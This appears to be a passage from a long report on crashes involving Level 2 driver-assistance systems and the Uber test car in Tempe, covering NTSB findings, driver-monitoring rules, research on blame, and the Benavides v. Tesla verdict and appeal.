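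BlueCruise had warned her 26 seconds earlier. In the last five seconds, it recorded her gaze as on the windscreen throughout and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a camera image from two seconds before impact showed a dark object in her hand. Investigators tested an identical car and found that the system could classify a look at a phone as a look at the road if the phone was in the driver's line of sight. They could not prove that she was looking at a phone, and she was also impaired by alcohol.

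Ford's cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Ford chose this limit because sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph limit. Ford also told investigators that it did not expect current automatic emergency braking to respond reliably to a stationary car at night at such speeds. The drivers were therefore the only reliable safeguard in these situations, but the system meant to monitor them detected no problem.

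The NTSB concluded that the probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors. The Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes impairment, which may be why he had stopped there. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and her distraction, probably by a phone. Her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise were contributing factors. The NTSB included the shortcomings of the driver monitoring in its findings but not in either statement of probable cause.

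### What a stricter monitor would catch

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety in Europe, already requires more for its top ratings than the 2022 Ford provided.

| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 s | Warning after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected when they add up to 10 s within 30 s |
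| Look at the road that resets the count | Usually 0.2 s | 2 s for repeated short looks |
| Phone in the driver's hand | Not detected | Detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away for at least 14 of 30 seconds, so he would probably have received another warning under these rules. We can't be sure, because the records don't show whether he looked at the road for two seconds between the two warnings. Another warning might not have saved anyone, since he had already responded to one and gone back to the screen almost at once. In Philadelphia, detecting the phone might have made more difference, though the driver would still have been impaired by alcohol after a warning.

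The NTSB asked Ford to make its monitoring count repeated short distractions, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at an object in front of it, and warn drivers sooner. It also wants BlueCruise to run only when emergency braking is on, and to limit speeding more tightly. The board can only recommend such changes. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to require better monitoring in all new Level 2 cars and to make manufacturers record what the automation and the driver were doing before a crash.

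Investigators need better records because they cannot fix a monitoring system without seeing its errors. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. The board had already asked NHTSA in 2020 to help develop standards for driver monitoring. NHTSA has done research since then but has not set any standards.

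### Tesla's supervised system in Europe and America

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) goes well beyond motorway driving, so its driver has to watch for many more kinds of hazard. The car now monitors the driver's eyes and head movements as well as steering, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026).

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, an international standard for driver assistance that requires constant supervision. The process took 18 months and covered more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia then accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests, as EU rules allow. The assessment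 behind the approval is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can read the figures Tesla has released but can't check how the regulator judged the monitoring.

Popa reports that NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners in the United States who were asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel, including 17 posted in 2026. Popa's headline describes all 43 as asleep, which the text does not support. NBC also found 13 citations police had issued to drivers in California. One owner who admitted that he sleeps while the car drives said that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved.

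People post videos because they are striking, and a few may be staged, so the 43 videos can't be used to estimate how many drivers fall asleep. If even some are genuine, though, the monitoring does not reliably keep drivers awake. That also weakens Tesla's evidence that its drivers show fewer signs of fatigue with the system on, because the figures come from the car's own monitoring and leave out any sleeping drivers it fails to detect. The Ford records from San Antonio and Philadelphia would likewise have counted as ten seconds of attentive driving in any such statistics.

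Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, asked the transportation secretary to explain by 30 September what federal regulators would do about sleeping drivers and whether Tesla's cabin camera is reliable. He also objected to a message encouraging drivers detected as drowsy to "stay focused with FSD".

Recommending automation to a drowsy driver may make him safer if he is going to keep driving anyway, because the car can hold its lane. But the automation needs an alert supervisor, and the car has just detected that he is not alert. He may also drive on when he would otherwise have stopped to rest, if he believes the automation makes it safe to continue.

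### Sharing the steering

Monitoring drivers penalises inattention but leaves their task dull. Designers can instead give drivers more to do. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, where the car kept heading for a motorcycle, drivers responded sooner when they shared the steering with the automation throughout than when it steered alone until they pushed against it. They also kept a larger safety margin, measured as the shortest time to collision.

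The difference in response times was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but the researchers detected the driver's response differently in each mode, which may account for part of it. They measured the safety margin the same way in both modes and found a smaller difference of 0.35 standard deviations. Its p-value of 0.03 is not very convincing because the study made eight such comparisons. At most, shared steering looks promising for drivers who already have their hands on the wheel and expect trouble.

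The study also suggests that designers should not judge shared steering by how much control drivers say they have. Only one of 15 predictions about how drivers' behaviour would relate to their feelings of control, cooperation and responsibility held. Drivers reported slightly more control on runs when they reacted later. George and colleagues suggest that a late response requires a bigger movement, which may make people more aware of having acted.

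Evidence from owners is less direct but covers real cars. In *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), 1,260 owners watched videos of motorway situations and said what they would do with their Level 2 system on. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed shared steering, while Tesla's and GM's did not at the time. When a pickup towing a trailer swerved ahead, owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 48% less likely than owners of the Tesla and GM systems to say they would have no hands on the wheel, and 29% more likely to say they would steer towards one side of the lane.

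The two groups were about equally likely to say they would drive with no hands on the wheel on an empty stretch of road. That is a serious limitation, because attention usually lapses when nothing is happening. The owners had also chosen their cars, so the groups may have differed from the start, and they were only saying what they would do. Most owners of every brand believed their system stayed on while they steered, which was true of Ford's and Nissan's but not of Tesla's and GM's. Since the two groups had similar beliefs, any effect of the design on their behaviour probably comes from habit rather than from knowing how the car works.

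BlueCruise allowed this kind of shared steering in both fatal crashes, but neither driver was using it. The option does little for a driver who would rather not steer. Requiring him to steer keeps him involved, but then the system isn't hands-free.

### Limits on roads and speeds, and training

Ford allows hands-free driving only on motorways it has mapped and approved, and the car enforces this limit. The NTSB praised the restriction because it does not depend on drivers obeying the manual. It keeps the automation away from junctions and pedestrians, which the system isn't built to handle. But the restriction does not make drivers more attentive, and the approved roads, where both crashes happened, are the ones that give drivers the least to do.

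Limits on speed help more directly, because they give the supervisor more time to react. A car covers 100 metres in about 3.1 seconds at 72.4 mph and in 5 seconds at 45 mph. The investigators thought Ford's collision warning and emergency braking would also have been more likely to help in the Philadelphia crash at the lower speed. BlueCruise could run at up to 80 mph hands-free and 113 mph with hands on the wheel, and its optional speed control let drivers choose to go 20 mph over the limit. A manufacturer could limit the automation to speeds at which it can stop for a stationary car, which would reduce the driver's burden without requiring more attention.

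Training is useful for teaching drivers facts that they can't safely discover for themselves. For example, it would have helped Ford owners to know that the cruise control ignores stopped cars at speeds above 65 mph, and a quiz like the Dutch one could test whether they knew. But knowing that they should watch the road won't keep drivers watching it. The briefings in the Japanese experiment didn't detectably change how much trust grew with use, and the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either BlueCruise crash.

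### The cost to acceptance

Most owners do not want a more active role. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, only 13% to 18% of each brand's owners preferred to be involved in the steering, and about two-thirds or more preferred to let the system handle things. Some Ford customers pay extra for hands-free driving, which the company sells by subscription. A manufacturer that requires drivers to hold the wheel again, or warns them twice as often as its rivals do, may lose sales to those rivals.

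A design can sometimes improve both safety and comfort. About half of Autopilot's reminders, some 1,900 in a month, went to people who had a hand on the wheel. With a camera, the system could have skipped the reminders for those who were also watching the road, making the rest less annoying and easier to take seriously. Owners also liked their system's response to steering better if they thought it stayed on while they steered. They may welcome the option to join in, as the forecasters in the algorithm experiments welcomed the option to adjust a number.

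It is harder to persuade people to accept a system that requires their participation. Some owners would not steer or put a hand on the wheel in any of the situations they saw. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a system that needs the driver's continuous involvement might benefit these owners, though these owners are presumably also the least likely to buy one.

Voluntary improvements are therefore likely to reach the wrong drivers first. A common minimum standard avoids this because no manufacturer can attract customers by demanding less attention than the standard requires. Since July 2026 the European Union has required all new cars to have a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction. American law sets no such minimum, so carmakers there can still offer fewer warnings as a convenience.

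## When it is fair to blame the supervisor

If a carmaker designs its cars to give fewer warnings because customers prefer it, and a driver looks away and kills someone, the company and the driver have both contributed to the death, but they may not both deserve blame. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but has done nothing wrong. Someone who texts while driving through a red light deserves blame even if he hits nobody. A person can also be answerable for a harm, meaning others may fairly demand an explanation from her and expect her to put things right. A hospital director may be answerable to a family for a surgeon's fatal mistake even if the director could not have prevented it.

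Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, similarly distinguishes owing an explanation from deserving resentment or censure. He argues that we can justly hold someone responsible only if she has control. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Matthias says that the operator of an ordinary machine accepts responsibility by using it as the manufacturer specified, because she knows from the manual what to expect. She is responsible if she burns down her house with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Society also accepts some losses without blaming anyone, such as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because her signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

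Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. He thinks that machines that keep learning in use will make these cases common. He imagines a lift system that adjusts itself to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since the sale.

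*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had only limited control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

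People can make two opposite errors when assigning blame. They may see a responsibility gap where there is none and blame nobody, even though someone had control. They may also create a moral crumple zone by blaming the wrong person, or by blaming one person for what several did. The first error can lead to the second, because an operator is convenient to blame when responsibility is unclear.

Elish cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, as a case where the operators escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. She infers that moral crumple zones are likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. That is plausible, but she chose her few cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens.

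The responsibility gap may be narrower than Matthias suggests. A manufacturer that cannot predict a particular error may still know that its machine will make errors of some kind, and it decides where to sell the machine and whom those errors could hurt. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

### The argument from fair opportunity

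The case against blaming supervisors can be set out in three steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if he had a fair opportunity to avoid it.
2. Long passive monitoring takes away an ordinary person's opportunity to catch a rare failure.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame a supervisor who misses such a failure after long passive monitoring.

An opportunity is fair in this sense if an ordinary person making a reasonable effort would have a good chance of taking it. The first premise explains why we excuse a driver whose brakes fail. The opportunity may come well before the crash, as it does for the drunk driver in the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

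The second premise is too strong, because monitoring makes failure more likely but not inevitable. Mackworth's participants caught most of the signals even in their second hour, and 72% of the drivers on Volvo's test track avoided the obstacle.

If 100 drivers make the same reasonable effort and each has a 28% chance of missing an obstacle, about 28 will crash, and they will differ from the others only in their luck. It seems harsh to blame them for a failure that the others were just as likely to have. A company that puts 100 people in this position, knowing the odds, can expect about 28 crashes and is better able than any driver to prevent them. The drivers in the real experiment were not all alike, since only those who reported high trust crashed, but trusting a car that has worked well is at most a small fault.

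The premise also applies only to lapses that a person doesn't choose. Mind-wandering often starts without a decision, but a driver has to decide to pick up a phone. Boredom makes the phone more tempting, which is a reason to blame him less, but he can still leave it alone.

### The drinker and the captain

One objection is that the supervisor chose to switch the system on. He knew that it could fail and that his job was to watch it, just as a drinker knows what alcohol will do to his driving. If so, he had his fair opportunity at the start of the trip.

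This comparison works only if the supervisor knew enough about the risk. Most adults know that alcohol impairs driving, but a driver who has completed 500 trips without trouble has no comparable knowledge of how often his car fails, and he may not know how quickly his attention fades. Ford's manual did not mention that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, so even a driver who had read it all could not have knowingly accepted that risk. On Matthias's account of manuals, Ford had not fully passed responsibility for it to the driver. The law also forbids drunk driving but permits these systems, which manufacturers advertise.

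Some supervisors do know enough for the comparison with the drinker to be fair. The Tesla owner who admitted that he sleeps while the car drives doesn't need fleet statistics to see that he isn't supervising it, and neither does a driver who switches the system on because he is already too tired to steer.

Another objection is that some roles carry responsibility without fault. A navy may remove a captain whose ship runs aground while he is asleep and a competent officer is on watch. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this, even though automation now does much of the flying. Perhaps the driver of an automated car has taken on such a role.

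But this objection is more about answerability than blame. The navy can remove the captain without claiming that he did anything wrong, because other people need to know who will answer for the ship. In return, he gets a great deal of power, such as training his officers, giving standing orders and refusing to sail in bad weather. A commuter can't retrain his car's software or find out what the last update changed. The executive who decides when the software is ready for the road is more like the captain.

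Holding supervisors to a captain's standard might still save lives if it made them more careful and the extra care helped. But if a failure leaves too little time to respond, punishing the supervisor can at most persuade other people to refuse the role.

### Three drivers

Some lapses of attention are worse than others, so supervisors should not all be judged alike. Suppose three people are driving Level 2 cars, and each car fails to brake for a pedestrian, who dies.

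The first driver has dozed off. If he set out after a night without sleep, he deserves much the same blame as the drinker, because he could have stayed at home. If he was well rested and the monotony made him drowsy, he deserves less, because the system made his drowsiness more likely, though he probably felt himself getting sleepy and could have stopped. If the car also responded to signs of drowsiness by recommending the automation, as Tesla's message did, the company shares the blame.

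The second driver is reading messages on his phone. He chose to look away, so he deserves blame for taking the risk. He also deserves blame for the death if an attentive driver could have stopped in time. If the pedestrian stepped out from behind a van too late for anyone to react, the driver was still reckless, but looking away did not cause the death.

The third driver is watching the road with his hands on the wheel when the car swerves towards the pedestrian, leaving him one second to respond. In experiments, drivers took nearly three seconds on average to take over. He had no fair opportunity to intervene and deserves no blame, although the family may still want to hear from him what happened. He would deserve some blame if he had set the system to drive well above the speed limit, because he would have reduced his own time to react.

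### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had given the safety driver behind the wheel her job of watching the road and the system and taking over in an emergency. The route was an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times.

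The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Is driving itself at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
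| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and does not predict that she will cross its path | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second, without an alert | Is looking down |
| 1 | Is still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over the steering | Turns the wheel |
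| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Has not yet braked |

The police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road and so needed about 22 metres to stop. At its normal speed it covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to react would therefore have had to notice Herzberg about 3.6 seconds before impact. In the dashcam recording she appears only two seconds before impact, too late for that driver to stop. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the recording. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

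So the safety driver had a fair opportunity, and she lost it by choice. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She had put the phone in the centre console before leaving the garage, when monotony could not yet have affected her, although that doesn't prove she already planned to watch it. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That makes the distraction less surprising and is a reason to blame her less, but many people in her position would have kept the phone in a bag.

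Uber had more opportunities to prevent the crash than the supervisor did, over a much longer period. Its engineers had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving.

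All of this left the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency, and Uber did little to make sure she was paying attention. It could review recordings of its drivers but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reported, and its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. After the crash, Uber restored the second driver, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and let Volvo's safety systems stay on. It told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Engineers can easily design for a crash they already know about, but restoring the second driver and Volvo's safety systems required no new technology.

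There was no responsibility gap in Tempe. The software failed largely because of rules people had written, and Uber could have foreseen that an experimental system would fail somehow. The NTSB nevertheless gave the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign fault, so these findings are not a ranking of blame.

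Prosecutors and courts did have to judge individual fault. A county prosecutor investigated Uber and cleared it of criminal charges (Awad and Levine, 2020, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*). A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

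Elish, writing before the NTSB finished its investigation, treated the safety driver as a likely moral crumple zone. The term fits her only in part, because she could probably have prevented the death and deserved some blame for it. But only she received a criminal sentence, though Uber had made her lapse more likely and more dangerous. The prosecutor may have been right that the evidence did not support a charge against Uber, but that would not make the company blameless, since serious wrongdoing is not always a provable crime.

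### Whom people blame

Awad, Levine and six colleagues tested whether the public's readiness to blame the human in such crashes reflects a general tendency. In five studies, Americans read about an imaginary car that killed a pedestrian. In the shared-control versions, one driver was in charge and the other was supposed to correct its mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver separately on a 100-point scale.

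When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, whether it was a human or a machine. When both drivers made mistakes, as in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the human more, but the size of the difference varied a good deal.

| Study | People in the analysis | What they read | Extra points of blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short scenarios about cars with two drivers | 16.9 |
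| 2 | 382 | The same kind of scenario | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The researchers expect juries to let manufacturers off too lightly when both the driver and the car make mistakes. Their last study, which had by far the largest sample and the one most like a jury pool, only weakly supports this, because a human and a machine in the same role received similar scores of about 69 and 66 points. Jurors also hear far more evidence than a newspaper article contains. The studies did not vary how long the human had been monitoring or how much warning he got, so they can't show whether people accept the argument from fair opportunity.

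There is better evidence that a human supervisor reduces the blame people assign to the machine. In the second study, a fully automated car that hit the pedestrian received 75.6 points, but a car that made the same mistake under human supervision received 59.5. Participants could give both drivers the maximum score for blame, so the scale did not force them to divide it. Having a backup does not seem to explain the drop either, because in the first study the machine received 68 points when its backup was another machine and 57.2 when its backup was a human. These results are consistent with the human acting as a moral crumple zone, though the first three studies pooled answers about blame with answers about who caused the death.

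Supervisors may judge themselves differently. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. An AI system left one, two, four or six actions available, depending on the group, and greyed out any others. After the last emergency, which ended in a crash, participants rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

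People with only one available action felt less responsible for the drone's crash than those with two or more. Having six options rather than two made no detectable difference to how responsible they felt. The one-option group also made better decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI always left the correct action available. They could have rejected that action, but participants in every group rarely rejected all their options, and doing so could not have saved the drone.

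Participants blamed the developer much the same in all four groups, even when they had no real choice. The findings about the AI are less clear. The paper's abstract reports no change, but its results section reports a statistically significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Both this experiment and the studies of car crashes suggest that people don't treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided among the parties.

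Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening supervisors' sense of responsibility, as long as they leave a meaningful choice. But the researchers designed the last emergency so that every available action would crash the drone. Participants with several options felt more responsible for the crash than those with one, although they were no more able to prevent it. A little control made people in the forecasting experiments more willing to use an algorithm, while the appearance of control in this study made people more likely to blame themselves when the system failed.

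## Who is legally liable

A supervisor is legally liable for a crash if they face punishment or a duty to pay compensation for it. This may not match how responsible they feel. Criminal law, negligence, product liability and insurance each have different rules for a person who was supervising a car.

Under criminal law, the person at the wheel of a Level 2 car is still the driver, so he can commit the same driving offences as if he were steering. Prosecutors usually have to prove personal fault, and a conviction can follow even if the car did most of the driving, as in Tempe. Negligence is a civil claim against someone who caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, in many places even if the manufacturer was careful. Insurance mostly determines who pays the victim first, and the insurer may then try to recover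 the money from someone else.

| | Level 2 driver looked away | Level 2 driver watched but had no time to react |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | May be guilty of a driving offence | Normally not guilty |
| Negligence | Normally liable | Normally not liable |
| Product liability | The manufacturer may share the bill if a defect contributed | The manufacturer may owe everything if a defect caused the crash |
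| Insurance | The driver's insurer normally pays the victim | Where payment depends on the driver's fault, the victim may have to sue the manufacturer |

Clearing a driver who had no time to react may make it harder for the victim to get compensation. Without a negligent driver to sue, she may have to prove that a complicated machine was defective, when the company she is suing holds most of the evidence.

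### The crash on Card Sound Road

The best-known American case on shared liability is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

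The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, decided which claims and experts the jury would hear and set out the facts both sides accepted. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet. At 62 mph, that gave him about 11 seconds, far more time than a driver has when a car suddenly swerves. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later said nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

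The car had more information than McGee. It detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched off about 1.65 seconds before impact and showed only a visual alert. Autopilot limited its speed to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator. About a minute earlier, the car had shown him a message that cruise control would not brake while he did that. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled the emergency braking.

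Tesla also had plenty of warning about McGee. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", or lockouts for ignoring Autopilot's warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

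### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with the car

The plaintiffs, Benavides's estate and Angulo, brought four claims. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two before trial, according to the law firm WSHB. She found no evidence that this particular car departed from its intended design, and no duty of care that would support a claim for negligent misrepresentation. The claims of defective design and failure to warn remained.

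Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, so a manufacturer cannot win merely by showing that the driver disobeyed the manual.

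The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the plaintiffs' three arguments against the design: the car did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads, did not use a camera to check that the driver was watching, and did not brake automatically for hazards outside its lane.

Tesla's strongest argument was about braking. It said the system was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped for the side of a parked vehicle at night at that speed. Its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo to support this. The Chamber adds that a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing and be hit from behind. Ford gave much the same reason why its system does not slow for stationary vehicles at motorway speeds.

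The answer on where drivers could use Autosteer was weaker. According to the manual, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on an unlit two-lane road with pedestrians. GM already restricted Super Cruise to approved roads. The Chamber replies that such restrictions were not customary in 2019 and that ordinary buyers did not expect them. That may defeat a claim under the consumer-expectations test, but it does not show that the restriction was an unreasonable alternative, since GM was already selling a system that had one.

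A manufacturer is liable for a defect in its car only if the defect helped cause the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and looked for it even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. But a driver who has to steer may be less willing to look away from the road for several seconds. No one can know what would have happened without Autopilot, but the court held that a crash can have several legal causes and that the plaintiffs needed evidence only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial one.

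On the failure to warn, Tesla argued that every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. For Judge Bloom, the relevant question was whether it was obvious that a driver should not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she held that reasonable people could disagree. McGee knew he was responsible for the car and that it would not stop at stop signs, but he also thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. The judge compared his view of himself to that of a captain with a capable first mate. A driver can therefore understand his legal position and still misjudge what the car will do.

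The evidence about marketing was more mixed than the verdict might suggest. The jury heard about Elon Musk's claims for the system, but McGee did not believe these had affected his decision to buy the car, and one of the plaintiffs' experts had no study showing that the name Autopilot confused people. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the court criticised the plaintiffs for taking Musk's statements out of context.

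### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Expert Institute reports compensatory damages of $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, which add up to the widely reported total of $129 million.

| | Jury's award | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
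| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total Tesla owes | | $242.57 million |

The jury awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone, and they make up 82% of what Tesla owes. The plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's $86.43 million share of the compensation from Tesla.

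The company had settled many similar cases or had them dismissed, but it risked a trial in this one and refused an offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported. After the verdict, it said a pretrial agreement would leave it paying far less than the jury had awarded, according to Michigan Public (2025).

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over crash data. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that the data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Without the manufacturer's records, a victim can seldom prove what an automated car detected.

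### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused on 20 February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

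Tesla's position has changed little. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the only cause of the injuries, that the car was not defective, and that the company had no duty to warn but had warned extensively. It also said the jury should not have heard about Musk's statements or other Autopilot crashes. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported in September the plaintiffs' reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee and that defects led to the crash.

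The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. The Chamber considers the facts of the two cases nearly identical. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Judge Bloom had let the jury decide the question because, in WSHB's account, Tesla's marketing and design choices together could show that it consciously disregarded a known risk.

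Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied that limit to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million, while Tesla and its supporters apply it only to Tesla's $42.57 million share. The Chamber also argues that, when compensation is this large, the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to that share.

| If the appeals court | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
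|---|---|---|
| Leaves the judgment alone | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Limits them to three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limits them to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Removes them | None | $42.57 million |
| Finds that Tesla was not liable at all | None | None |

The Chamber has a good argument for using Tesla's share. Under Judge Bloom's method, a company that was 1% responsible for $1 million of harm would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. On the other hand, a customer's carelessness does not change how badly the manufacturer behaved. Neither argument establishes what Florida's legislature meant, which the court will have to decide.

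The wider dispute is about incentives. The Chamber calls large verdicts an "innovation tax", because a manufacturer could avoid them by leaving driver assistance out of its cars. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The Chamber's warning that lives would be lost is persuasive for emergency braking, but less so for Level 2 steering, which brought little or no further benefit in the insurance data on older systems.

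The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also sided with Tesla. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for such systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again. On 9 November 2026, Curley (2026) reported that Tesla was urging the Eleventh Circuit to vacate the verdict and that the court had not yet ruled.

### If McGee had been the one hurt

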